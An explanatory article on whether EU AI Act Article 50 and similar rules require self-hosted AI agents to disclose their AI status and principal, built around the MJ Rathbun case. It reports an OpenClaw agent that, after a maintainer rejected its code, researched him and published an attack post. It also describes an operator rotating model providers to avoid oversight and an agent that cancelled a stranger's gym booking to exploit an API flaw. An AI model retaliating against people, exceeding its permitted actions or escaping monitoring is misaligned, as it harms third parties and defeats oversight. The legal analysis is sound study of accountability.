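# Do AI disclosure laws cover self-hosted agents that contact strangers?

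## What happens when a privately run AI agent contacts a stranger?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as email, a web browser or a code-hosting account to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input at each step. Companies sell agents as hosted products, but individuals also run their own. A self-hosted agent is one that a person installs and runs on a machine they control, usually by connecting open-source software to a language model of their choice. That person is the agent's operator.

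These agents send emails, comment on websites, submit code and change bookings, often dealing with strangers who neither set up the agent nor agreed to deal with it. The EU's AI Act, some US state laws and the terms of some online platforms require somebody, in some circumstances, to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Legislators largely had company chatbots and networks of social media bots in mind, and it is not obvious that their rules cover a hobbyist running an agent on a spare computer. A case from February 2026 shows why people might want the rules to cover such agents.

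### The MJ Rathbun case

Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, had written up a small possible speed improvement and left it open as a "good first issue", a task set aside for new contributors. Writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. An account named crabby-rathbun on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, then submitted a fix under the name MJ Rathbun. The account was run by an agent on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and accounts. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's log of what followed, records a 36% reduction in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

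Shambaugh closed the submission because the task was for human contributors. The agent searched his past contributions, found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, and wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and gatekeeping. It published the post on its own website and linked to it under the closed submission. The log lists these last steps under the heading "Counterattack". The original post stayed online. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reported on 12 February that an apology post had followed, but that the agent was still submitting code to other projects.

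The agent's post persuaded some readers. In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly in places where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

In a later post of the series, Shambaugh used the account's public activity data to check whether a person was typing. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was operating the account, but much weaker evidence on whether somebody had told the software to attack.

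The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, they call the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had put the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. They had told it to set its own scheduled reminders, look for projects, submit code, answer comments and keep a blog, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. Their own messages were five or ten words long. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says their only reaction to the bad reception was to tell the agent to "act more professional".

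They also switched between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. This makes it harder for a model company to notice a misbehaving agent and step in. The operator did not explain why they left the agent running for those six days. Their apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

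Outsiders can check very little of this account. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent, only a human posing as one. As evidence of autonomy, he cites how quickly long posts appeared back to back, and the contrast between their machine-like prose and the operator's misspelt, rambling statement. He also notes that the agent and the operator published matching versions of the agent's personality file, although the agent's copy lacked the last few lines. However, the operator cannot be verified, may have invented the file, and could have sent instructions at any point in the 59 hours. There is also some reason to consider a human impostor, since a Tsinghua University study that Shambaugh cites estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network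 meant for AI agents, came from humans posing as bots.

Willison had a similar doubt. The attack looked to him like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but he thought a person could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control. Shambaugh's odds are his own judgement, and he was the target, but he lays out the evidence against his view and the numbers seem reasonable. For disclosure, the difference between the 75% and 20% scenarios matters less than the online argument about it would suggest, because in both of them software addressed a stranger and a person was behind the software. There was no AI to disclose only in the remaining 5% scenario.

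### What the agent disclosed, and where

Accounts of the case differ on whether the agent was open about being an AI. Shambaugh lists its "identification as an OpenClaw agent" among the things already in place before the attack. In *No One to Blame*, a paper on situations where nobody can answer for an AI system's actions, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) write that the agent had a "fully constructed human-passing digital identity". Both descriptions are fair because they apply to different web pages.

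The GitHub profile describes Rathbun as a "Scientific Coder & Crustacean Enthusiast" and includes a list of programming languages and a crab fact of the day. It does not state that the account belongs to an AI. The only hints are the crab emoji and a copy of OpenClaw's source code among the account's projects. Willison noticed the crustaceans at once, but he writes about this software for a living, and OpenClaw was less than three months old. The website's biography, *About MJ Rathbun*, introduces "a scientific programmer with a profound expertise" in five languages and mentions neither an AI nor an operator.

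The agent was more open on its blog about being an AI. In the log of 11 February it complained that Shambaugh had closed its submission "because I'm an AI agent". Three days later, *Exploring OpenClaw Skills for Coding Workflows* (Rathbun, 2026) ended with the footer "Posted automatically via OpenClaw". Both came after the rejection, but a reader commenting under one of Shambaugh's posts recalled that his closing message had cited the website's admission that Rathbun was not a real person. That fits with Shambaugh's statement that he already knew he was dealing with an agent when the attack appeared. So the information was on the website for anyone who looked. In its comment to Shambaugh, the agent linked to the attack and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder", but did not disclose that it was an AI, at least as Willison quotes it.

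The agent gave no useful information about whom it was acting for. In one comment, which Shambaugh quotes and rightly calls confused, it wrote that it "was deployed by MJ (crabby-rathbun)", naming itself as its own deployer. The operator's statement didn't identify them either. Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun* quotes its opening, "I'm not going to tell you who I am." Nguyen and colleagues write that the operator remained unidentifiable "for over a week", which understates the problem, since the person who spoke up after six days still gave no name. The AI Incident Database's *mj rathbun* listing gives the responsible party as "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun".

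Status disclosure means telling a person that they are dealing with an AI, and principal disclosure means telling them on whose behalf the AI acts. Shambaugh knew that he was dealing with an AI but not on whose behalf it acted. Because he knew the agent's status, he could apply matplotlib's rule that new code needs a human in the loop. He could also tell that the tirade did not come from "an obsessive human who might wish me physical harm".

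He had no one to ask to make the agent stop, so he had to publish an appeal for its owner to get in touch. Since anyone could claim to be the owner, he asked claimants to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts to prove that they controlled it. A rule requiring principal disclosure would have helped him a good deal, provided that the name was real, while status disclosure alone would have changed little.

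### The parts of a self-hosted agent and the people behind them

We need to know who was involved before we can ask who should have told Shambaugh these things, and a self-hosted agent involves more parties than its operator. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) surveys OpenClaw and similar software and describes a common design.

The framework runs continuously, waiting for an event, which can be an incoming message or a scheduled trigger. When one arrives, the framework assembles a prompt from the agent's identity files, its stored memory, descriptions of the available tools and the event itself, and sends this to the language model. The model may reply with a request to use a tool, such as to send an email or run a command. The framework carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the task is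 finished or it reaches a limit on the number of steps. The agent contacts strangers through these tools. Because a scheduled trigger can start the process, a stranger may receive a message that no human asked for that day or knew about.

| Part | What it does | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Runs the loop and connects the model to everything else | The framework's developers |
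| Language model | Produces the text and selects the tools | A model company that sells remote access, or the developer of a model that the operator runs locally |
| Personality file | Sets the agent's name, manner and rules in plain text | The framework's developers (the template), the operator and the agent itself, which can edit the file |
| Tools and skills | Let the agent send, post, search or buy | The framework's developers and third-party authors |
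| Accounts | Supply the name under which strangers meet the agent | The platform that hosts the account, and whoever registered it |
| Host | Runs the software | The operator, or a company that rents them a machine |

The first row alone covers many people. Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw and renamed it more than once in its first months, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. The first commit was on 25 November 2025, and by mid-February 2026 Willison (2026) counted 600 contributors. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the framework's open-source licence disclaims liability all along this chain, so each party can shift responsibility to the next. Deciding which of them counts as a "provider" or a "deployer" under the EU AI Act is a difficult legal question. In practice, though, only the operator of MJ Rathbun knew how all the parts fitted together. The operator is therefore the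 obvious person to put a duty on, but is also the hardest to find.

An operator would most naturally write "tell people you are an AI" in the agent's personality file, which in OpenClaw is SOUL.md. Its default text includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Nguyen and colleagues argue from this that Rathbun's human-seeming identity grew out of the default configuration and that the operator had not set out to disguise anything. The version that the operator published is consistent with that. It tells the agent that it is a "scientific programming God", that it should have strong opinions and that it should not back down, but it doesn't tell the agent to hide or reveal that it is an AI. If the file is genuine, it seems more likely that nobody thought about disclosure than that the operator planned to deceive people.

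Adding the missing sentence would help, but perhaps not reliably. Pirch and colleagues stress that text in these files only guides the model and that later material in the conversation can override it. An operator who wanted every email to carry a disclosure would do better to have the mail tool append one automatically, so that disclosure didn't depend on the model.

### Two agents that did it differently

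Shambaugh's second post drew a long comment from another OpenClaw agent, called Ember. Ember said in the first line that it was an OpenClaw agent and that "my human" had posted the comment. Status disclosure was therefore immediate and clear, but principal disclosure was only partial, because readers could see the account name thecompanygardener but not who that person was. Ember also said its configuration required it to ask before acting externally, which, if true, is close to the opposite of "you respond, dont ask me".

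The first reply to Ember was "Nobody's reading this AI generated slop comment, sorry". Another reader objected that he had read it and saw value in doing so. Status disclosure worked here, because both readers knew an AI had written the comment and could decide for themselves whether it was worth reading. But disclosure can also lead people to reject an agent's work. Shambaugh turned down Rathbun's code because an AI had submitted it, and the first reader dismissed Ember's comment for the same reason. An operator who wants strangers to accept an agent's work therefore has a motive not to disclose that it is an AI, and good manners alone probably won't produce much disclosure.

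In the other case there was no conversation. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that had been working on an Australian gym's booking website. The agent found that the site's programming interface did not check whether a user had permission to cancel other people's reservations. As a test, it successfully cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of a waiting list. It then told its user that they had moved from fourth place to third.

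The person who lost their place was a complete stranger and was harmed more than someone who only receives an odd email. But the agent acted through a booking system and never needed to address them, so a rule about what an AI must disclose in conversation would not have applied. This person would probably also care more about whose software cancelled the booking than about whether software had done it.

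### What the makers of prominent agents document

Three incidents cannot show what is normal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the nearest thing to a survey and covers 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers found 95 candidates by putting research queries to language models, then kept those that met three sets of criteria. An agent had to be able to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, change things in the world through its tools and handle a variety of tasks. It also had to be significant, meaning that it had heavy search traffic or at least 20,000 GitHub stars, or that its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry safety initiatives. Finally, it had to be a publicly available, general-purpose product that worked with minimal configuration. The 30 that passed were 12 chat applications, 5 browser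 agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields of information for each agent, with each person responsible for particular fields across all the agents, and a second person reviewed every entry. They also gave the companies four weeks to correct the drafts, though only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. One field, "Identify to humans", records whether an agent identifies itself as an AI to people other than its user, which is status disclosure to strangers under another name. (It also covers watermarks and similar marks on an agent's output.)

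The researchers found no documented default of disclosing for 21 of the 30 agents. The platforms for businesses generally leave it to the customer to inform people. Staufer and colleagues write that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature" by default, whether to their users or to anyone else. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* repeats that claim in its main text and gives the figure of 21 in a footnote. The claim goes further than the evidence, because the researchers read documentation and looked at interfaces and demos but ran no experiments on how the agents behave. An agent that always introduces itself as an AI would still count among the 21 if its maker had never written this down. An entry in the disclosure field also does not prove that an agent discloses in practice. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the researchers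 inferred disclosure from a company policy against impersonating humans.

This evidence applies to hobbyists only indirectly. OpenClaw was five weeks old at the cutoff and is not among the products the researchers considered, and the requirement for minimal configuration would exclude many home-built set-ups anyway. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller or newer agents may follow different patterns. If companies with legal departments mostly leave the default undocumented, it would be surprising if hobbyists did better on average. But an average may not be very informative here, because practice can vary widely between agents. Rathbun and Ember ran on the same framework in the same month. Ember's first line to a stranger identified it as an AI, while people had to infer what Rathbun was from the crabs on its profile.

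## What does Article 50 of the EU AI Act require of AI agents?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest obligations on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 50 is a transparency rule that also covers ordinary software, such as chatbots and image generators. It has applied since 2 August 2026, almost six months after MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh, so nobody in that case had a duty under it. If the same thing happened today, whether anyone had a duty would depend mainly on who counts as the agent's provider and who counts as its deployer.

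A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the system is free. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The same person can be both a provider and a deployer.

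| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider of a system intended to interact directly with people | Design it so that those people learn they are interacting with an AI |
| 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates synthetic audio, images, video or text | Mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated |
| 50(3) | Deployer of an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system | Tell the people exposed to it that it is operating |
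| 50(4) | Deployer of a system that produces deepfakes, or text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content |
| 50(5) | Anyone with one of the duties above | Give the information clearly, in accessible form, at the latest at the first interaction or exposure |

Only Article 50(1) requires anyone to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI. This duty falls on the provider, who must meet it in advance through the system's design. A company that buys an agent and has it email strangers has no duty of its own under Article 50 to tell them that an AI is writing to them. As a deployer, it would have to make a disclosure only if the agent inferred emotions from people's faces or voices, sorted people by their biometric data, made a deepfake or published certain kinds of text.

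This division makes sense for a finished product, because a chatbot's developer is well placed to make it disclose that it is an AI. It works much less well for software that users can edit. If an operator deletes the line that makes an agent disclose itself, the original provider has still supplied a compliant design, and Article 50 does not expressly require a deployer to keep that design intact. How far Article 50 covers such agents therefore depends largely on whether someone who assembles or alters one at home becomes its provider.

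### The status of the Guidelines

The Act gives little detail on any of this, and agents were not the obvious case it was written for. The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains the Guidelines on Article 50, gives the fullest official interpretation. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission wrote them partly for the national authorities that enforce the Act, which will probably follow them unless a court rules otherwise.

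The Commission approved the content of the Guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before Article 50 began to apply. The cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (European Commission, 2026), states that the Guidelines would become applicable only on formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The Commission has since adopted them, according to its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), last updated on 5 November. The page offers the Guidelines in every official EU language except Romanian but gives no adoption date.

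### Which agents count as interactive

In the Guidelines, the Commission says Article 50(1) applies only if four elements are present: there is an AI system, it is intended to interact, the interaction is direct, and the other party is a natural person (a human being).

An agent built on a language model easily meets the first element, but a traditional out-of-office reply does not. Interaction means a two-way exchange with a "genuine conversational or responsive character". The person must be able to send the system something, for instance by email, and the system must be able to respond. One message and one reply are enough. The human doesn't have to start the exchange, which matters because agents often write first.

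An interaction is direct only if the AI system itself reaches the person. The rule doesn't cover a customer service worker who drafts replies with AI and then sends them. But a message isn't exempt just because a human could have checked it. A human must have properly reviewed it and sent it as the main party to the conversation. By this test, MJ Rathbun's comments on GitHub were direct, because its operator had told it to answer people without asking. Ember's comment probably wasn't direct, if its human really did review and post it. Ember's provider may therefore have had no duty to arrange for disclosure, though Ember clearly disclosed that it was an AI.

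The last element excludes calls between machines that no person is meant to see, but not a chain of agents in which the final one talks to a human.

Under paragraph 31, Article 50(1) covers AI agents that are "capable of interacting" with the people who instruct them, or with anyone else, while they carry out a task. The Commission's examples are making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating or concluding contracts and making purchases. The Commission accepts that providers often can't predict whom an agent will meet. When they can't, they should design the agent "at the architecture level", and also instruct it, to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a human is reasonably likely. Someone acting for a company counts as a human here.

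Under paragraph 31, agents must also disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting" to strangers as well as users. If this reading of the Act is correct, Shambaugh would today be entitled to both status disclosure and principal disclosure.

The requirement to build disclosure into the architecture and also instruct the agent to disclose is sensible, because later material can override an instruction in a personality file. An agent with only OpenClaw's default personality text at the time would have had neither safeguard.

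### Does paragraph 31 go further than the Act?

Article 50(1) applies to systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", which is a narrower test than whether a system is capable of doing so. Almost any agent with access to email or a browser can reach a stranger, even if its provider built it to sort files. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider that had documented an agent purely as a private file organiser could reasonably object that the Commission had replaced the Act's test of intention with its own test of capability.

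The European Commission's wording is not consistent either. *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, its set of answers to common questions, says the system must be "designed for a genuine two-way exchange with people", which is closer to the Act than paragraph 31 is.

Still, this objection seems weaker than it first looks. Nearly all agents are intended to interact directly with natural persons, simply because they take instructions from a person, usually in a chat. Once Article 50(1) applies to a system, its provider has to inform "the natural persons concerned". A stranger who gets an email from the agent and can reply to it is surely one of them. This reading doesn't require "intended" to mean "capable". A provider who expressly ruled out contact with strangers would still have an argument, but people connect agents to mail and chat accounts largely so that the agents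 can send messages.

The duty to name the principal is much harder to defend. The Act requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, but does not mention whose system it is. Elsewhere in the Guidelines, the Commission's paragraph on the substance of the notice mentions only the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other party. The answers to common questions do not mention principals either. For data protection reasons, the Commission even advises keeping information about who created content out of the marking process.

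An earlier reading of the Act also counts against it. In *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a policy brief for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, Chan (2025) argued that people would benefit from knowing whose AI system had produced something, but concluded that Article 50 did not require this and that "future efforts" might have to.

The stated aims of Article 50 include reducing impersonation and fraud, which supports the Commission's position. If an agent negotiates on behalf of an unnamed person, the other party doesn't know whom they are dealing with or who will answer for the result. The Commission justifies the duty partly by saying that someone should be accountable for the consequences of an agent's actions. This is a good reason to have such a rule, but it's weak evidence that the legislators enacted one. A court could easily accept the wide scope of paragraph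 31 for status disclosure and still reject principal disclosure. That would be unfortunate for people in Shambaugh's position, because the information he lacked was the operator's name.

Paragraph 31 also does not specify what counts as naming someone. The developer of a framework does not know who will run it, so a compliant design would presumably have to ask for a name during set-up and pass on whatever the operator typed. MJ Rathbun could have announced that it was acting for "crabby-rathbun", which would not have helped anyone identify the operator. The Commission describes a more reliable method in a footnote. EU Digital Identity Wallets, which hold official electronic credentials, could store attestations of an agent's identity and authority, which other people could verify. But the Commission offers this only as an example of good disclosure, and only "to the extent feasible".

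### What counts as telling someone

Providers can choose how their systems disclose. According to the Guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but each new person needs their own, so an agent that has informed one maintainer must also inform the next one who joins the discussion. The Commission's examples include an email from an AI agent with an AI label at the top. The agent must also disclose what it is when someone asks or seems confused about this. In riskier settings, such as financial advice or conversations with people in distress, it may have to repeat the notice.

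The Commission also lists methods that are not enough by themselves:

- a notice that appears only in terms and conditions, a URL or documentation
- a machine-readable mark that the person can't perceive
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a purely technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs"

MJ Rathbun would have done badly against this list. The admission on its website was no substitute for a notice in the GitHub discussion, and the crabs on its profile were ambiguous at best. The footer "Posted automatically via OpenClaw" came at the end and named software few readers would have recognised. Ember's opening line, by contrast, would have been enough for status disclosure.

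A provider does not have to disclose that a system is an AI if this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The standard draws on the average consumer in EU consumer law. To use the exception, a provider has to work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target audience, and then consider what an average member of that group would notice. The Commission would limit the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". A provider cannot rely on the exception if the system may interact with the general public, including children or elderly people to whom its nature is less obvious.

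One of the Commission's examples exempts code assistance and code review chatbots that are available only to professional developers, who know the tools are software and have no reason to expect a human. This example doesn't fit a coding agent that contributes to a public project from an unknown account, because the maintainer has every reason to expect a person and anyone on the internet can join the discussion.

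Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an agent, but that does not seem to give a provider an excuse, because the test concerns the average member of the likely audience, not the particular person who received the message. The provider also has to apply this test when designing the system, before it knows who that person will be.

### Marking, and the argument about actions

Article 50(2) requires a mark meant for software to read. It may be metadata attached to a file or a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the content itself. To check whether AI produced something, a person runs a detection tool, which the provider must make available. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible.

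A provider may rely on a mark that the model company has already added, but must still show that it complies. This would be convenient for providers of most self-hosted agents, which generate text with a model that somebody else trained. It's less clear how well the mark would work. Chan notes that watermarks are less reliable in text than in images, audio or video, and even less reliable in short texts.

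Under the Guidelines, several things that agents produce need no mark. The most important is source code, and the exclusion can extend to comments and contextual information that are integral to it. The Guidelines also exclude very short strings, intermediate reasoning, messages that only machines will process, and light editing, such as correcting the grammar of human-written text.

Before the Guidelines appeared, it was unclear whether an agent's actions also needed a mark, since an agent can click "like", buy a ticket or cancel a booking without writing anything for people to read. Chan argued that Article 50(2) probably covered web requests (the messages a program sends to a website) and browser actions such as clicks.

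The argument starts from Article 50(2), which requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text and other content to mark "the outputs of the AI system". Most agents run on models that generate text, so they are within scope. The Act's definition of an AI system lists examples of outputs, including "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments", and a purchase fits that description. The list is also open-ended, and many actions are text anyway, because the model writes the request that the software then sends.

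Chan adds that marking actions would serve the purpose of Article 50, since people may mistake an agent's likes and shares for human opinion. Marking would also be easy. A provider could add a line such as "AI_generated: True" to each web request, with a digital signature so that the recipient could check who made the mark and whether anyone had changed it. The mark could also include a pseudonymous tag for the user. A platform that noticed abuse could report the tag to the provider, who could then stop that user without the platform learning the user's name.

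Under paragraph 63 of the Commission's Guidelines, Article 50(2) covers an agent's action if it results in AI-generated audio, images, video or text that people can perceive. It does not cover actions "not intended to be directly perceived by natural persons", such as web requests and browser actions, both of which Chan wanted to include. If an agent posts a comment through a browser, the comment therefore needs a mark because people read it, but the clicks that posted it do not.

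Chan's reading follows the word "outputs" more closely, while the Commission's gives more weight to the four kinds of content listed just before it. The Commission's reading is probably more natural for the request that fetches a weather forecast. It fits likes less well, since people see them and are influenced by them, though likes are not obviously AI-generated text or images. The Guidelines don't address likes directly, and a court could still side with Chan on them.

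Strangers may not have lost much by this. On Chan's reading, when the agent that cancelled somebody's gym reservation tried to move its user up the waiting list, its cancellation request would have carried a mark that the gym's booking system could read, but the person who lost their place would still have seen nothing. Chan also concedes that deleting a single line removes such a mark. Operators of self-hosted agents control the software that adds the line, so marking would mostly identify the agents of operators who hadn't thought about it, though they may well be the larger group. For the rest, Chan suggests that websites could require signed marks and reject requests without them.

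### A code submission, an email and a blog post

Suppose an agent submits a change to a public software project, describes it in a few paragraphs and later answers the maintainer's comments, all without human review. The code needs no mark. A provider might argue that a one-line note attached to the code doesn't either, because it is part of the code's context, but that argument would be weak for several paragraphs of explanation and would fail for replies to the maintainer. More importantly, Article 50(1) has no exception for source code. The maintainer and the agent can reply to each other, and the European Commission's examples of interactive systems include coding agents that can interact directly with people. The provider must therefore have designed the agent to tell the maintainer that it is an AI and, if paragraph 31 is right, who it is working for.

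When an agent emails a stranger, Article 50(1) requires a disclosure that the recipient will notice, and Article 50(2) requires a mark in the text. Article 50(4) does not apply because private correspondence is not published.

The harder case is an agent that writes from its operator's own account, under the operator's name. This is the reverse of the MJ Rathbun case, because the recipient can see who is behind the message but not that an AI wrote it, and will naturally assume the operator did. Since paragraph 31 lists managing correspondence as an example, the provider has to build in a label for this use too. If the operator properly reviews each draft and sends it personally, Article 50(1) does not require telling the recipient, but the text should still carry its machine-readable mark.

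Article 50 gives people the weakest protection against an agent's blog post that names them, although a blog post did the damage in Shambaugh's case. Unless the agent answers comments under the post, it is difficult to call reading it an interaction, so Article 50(1) may not apply. But the Commission accepts that AI content which elicits a human response can be part of an interaction, and MJ Rathbun linked to its post while arguing with Shambaugh, so a court could rule either way.

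The post would certainly need a machine-readable mark under Article 50(2), but the mark would help only readers who already suspected that an AI wrote it and checked for a mark. A visible label at the top would have been far more useful to the people who followed a link straight to MJ Rathbun's blog and took the agent's side.

Article 50(4) requires visible labels on text, but only if the text informs the public on a matter of public interest, whether or not it names anybody. It binds only deployers, so the exclusion for personal, non-professional use may exempt a hobbyist. The Commission interprets public-interest text broadly, counting opinions as well as facts and including any scientific or cultural development that people may want to debate. An essay attacking a maintainer for refusing code from AI agents is arguably about such a development, while a post that merely insults a neighbour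 is not. The separate duty to label deepfakes covers only images, audio and video, so it would apply if an agent invented a realistic photograph but not if it invented a written quotation.

The labelling duty does not apply to text that a human has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, including the facts. MJ Rathbun's operator says they did not read the attack before it appeared, so they could not have used this exception. The Commission adds in the Guidelines that the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy to find. A deployer who wants to stay anonymous would therefore have to use the AI label, because publishing without it would require something close to principal disclosure.

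### Older agents and older posts

Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026 to every system within its scope, including those already in service. The only grace period was for the marks required by Article 50(2). An amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add them to systems that were on the market or in service before 2 August. According to Chan, the original proposal would have given them until February 2027. Most agents both interact with people and generate text, so providers of older agents had extra time to add the marks but no extra time to start telling people that they were dealing with an AI.

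Under the Guidelines, AI-written text on a matter of public interest needs a label if a deployer publishes it on or after 2 August, even if the AI wrote it earlier. Text that was already public before that date doesn't need one. MJ Rathbun published its attack in February, so the post could stay online without a label.

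## Who is the provider of an agent assembled at home?

Article 50 requires the provider of an AI system to build in disclosure and to mark text. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is the provider. An agent assembled at home combines free software, somebody else's language model and the operator's own settings, so the candidates are whoever maintains the software, the company behind the model, and the operator who put the parts together. More than one of them could qualify, or possibly none.

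The finished agent is almost certainly an AI system under the EU AI Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents meet every element of this definition, although the Act does not define "agent" itself.

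Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, whether an agent assembled at home has a provider depends on who develops it, whether they place it on the market or put it into service, and whether they do so under their own name or trademark.

### Who controls OpenClaw?

OpenClaw began as a weekend project at Peter Steinberger's home in Austria. He joined OpenAI in February 2026. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" with the company's continued support.

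That foundation now exists. The launch post, *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation*, describes it as an American non-profit with a full-time staff and says it will keep the software under the permissive, open-source MIT licence. According to the post, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." Steinberger also leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on shared product improvements. OpenAI is a major donor to the foundation, though the University of Michigan is the largest. Companies such as Red Hat and Tencent supply maintainers.

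A version for organisations, which is also free, has a similar history. OpenAI started it and then donated it to the foundation, which has developed it further with Red Hat and NVIDIA (Lin, 2026, *OpenClaw Enterprise*).

The foundation is the most natural candidate for provider of these people and organisations. It is a legal person and releases the software under the OpenClaw name, whereas a volunteer who contributes a bug fix supplies nothing to the public under their own name. OpenAI has influence through its funding and its employment of Steinberger, but a provider must develop and supply a system under its own name, and OpenClaw does not carry OpenAI's name.

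### Is the framework an AI system or only a component?

The MIT licence does not exempt the foundation from Article 50, because Article 2(12) excludes open-source AI systems from most of the Act but not from the transparency duties. The foundation has a better defence in paragraph 24 of the Guidelines, where the European Commission exempts free and open-source components. These include software, models and tools that people integrate into an AI system, as long as they do not themselves constitute one "in part or in whole". Read literally, "in part" would defeat the exemption, because every component is part of some system. The Commission presumably means that a component is exempt unless it already meets the Act's definition of an AI system.

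OpenClaw does not infer anything on its own, and it produces no outputs until somebody connects a model. The project's own language sometimes fits this view. Lin describes OpenClaw's early success as that of a good model paired with a "harness", meaning the software around a model. The Guidelines also offer some support. In the Commission's main example of a provider, a company supplies an application that customers can use "without the need for modifications or additional components". OpenClaw needs at least one additional component, the model that does the inference.

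The opposing case starts from what the project offers people. OpenClaw's README, the introductory page that accompanies the code, calls it a personal AI assistant and describes the central program as "just the control plane — the product is the assistant". OpenClaw connects to WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and other channels, and comes with an installer and a default personality. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on its provider's promotional material, and the README promotes a working assistant. Nannini and colleagues also regard the use of external tools as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model, and OpenClaw adds that ability.

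The second view seems stronger, mainly because the first would let a company avoid the disclosure duty in Article 50(1) by selling a chatbot that is complete except for the model and asking each customer to paste in an access key for one. A court would probably resist that result. Still, the definition requires a system that infers, and the foundation could reasonably argue that it doesn't supply one.

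The argument doesn't apply to bundles. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, mentioned in OpenClaw's launch post, installs the framework and NVIDIA's own open models with a single command. The package can infer as soon as it is running, and NVIDIA supplies it under its own brand. NVIDIA is therefore much more likely to be the provider of an agent built this way than the foundation is to be the provider of a standard installation. Two hobbyists could have nearly identical agents with different providers because they used different installation commands.

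### Does giving software away place it on the market?

To be a provider, the foundation must develop an AI system and also place it on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying a system for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. Whether the foundation has made the system available therefore depends on whether its activity is commercial, even if it charges nothing.

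The Act does not define commercial activity. The Commission refers readers to its Blue Guide, a general guide to EU product rules, for the concept of placing on the market. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Supply by a non-profit can count, depending on factors such as how regular it is and what the non-profit intends. Occasional supply by a hobbyist normally doesn't count.

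Other EU laws raise the same problem. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products and is reproduced by Prighter, defines "making available on the market" in the same terms as the AI Act, so a ruling under one law would probably influence the other. The recitals of the EU's product liability directive, reproduced by Lexaris, treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers but do not count "the mere source code of software" as a product. OpenClaw goes beyond publishing source code, since it offers an installer for ordinary computers, but the directive has a different purpose and provides only an analogy.

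In November 2025, Steinberger had a good argument that he was sharing a hobby project. The foundation's argument is weaker because it has paid staff, releases software continually and works with more than 30 organisations. Some of its donors and partners sell things that OpenClaw makes more useful, such as access to models. It also reports 4.5 million new agents a week, which is hard to call occasional supply. On the other hand, it is a non-profit that gives the software away, and it didn't mention selling support or users' data in its launch post. Companies also donate to many projects without turning them into businesses. The Act could reasonably be read either way.

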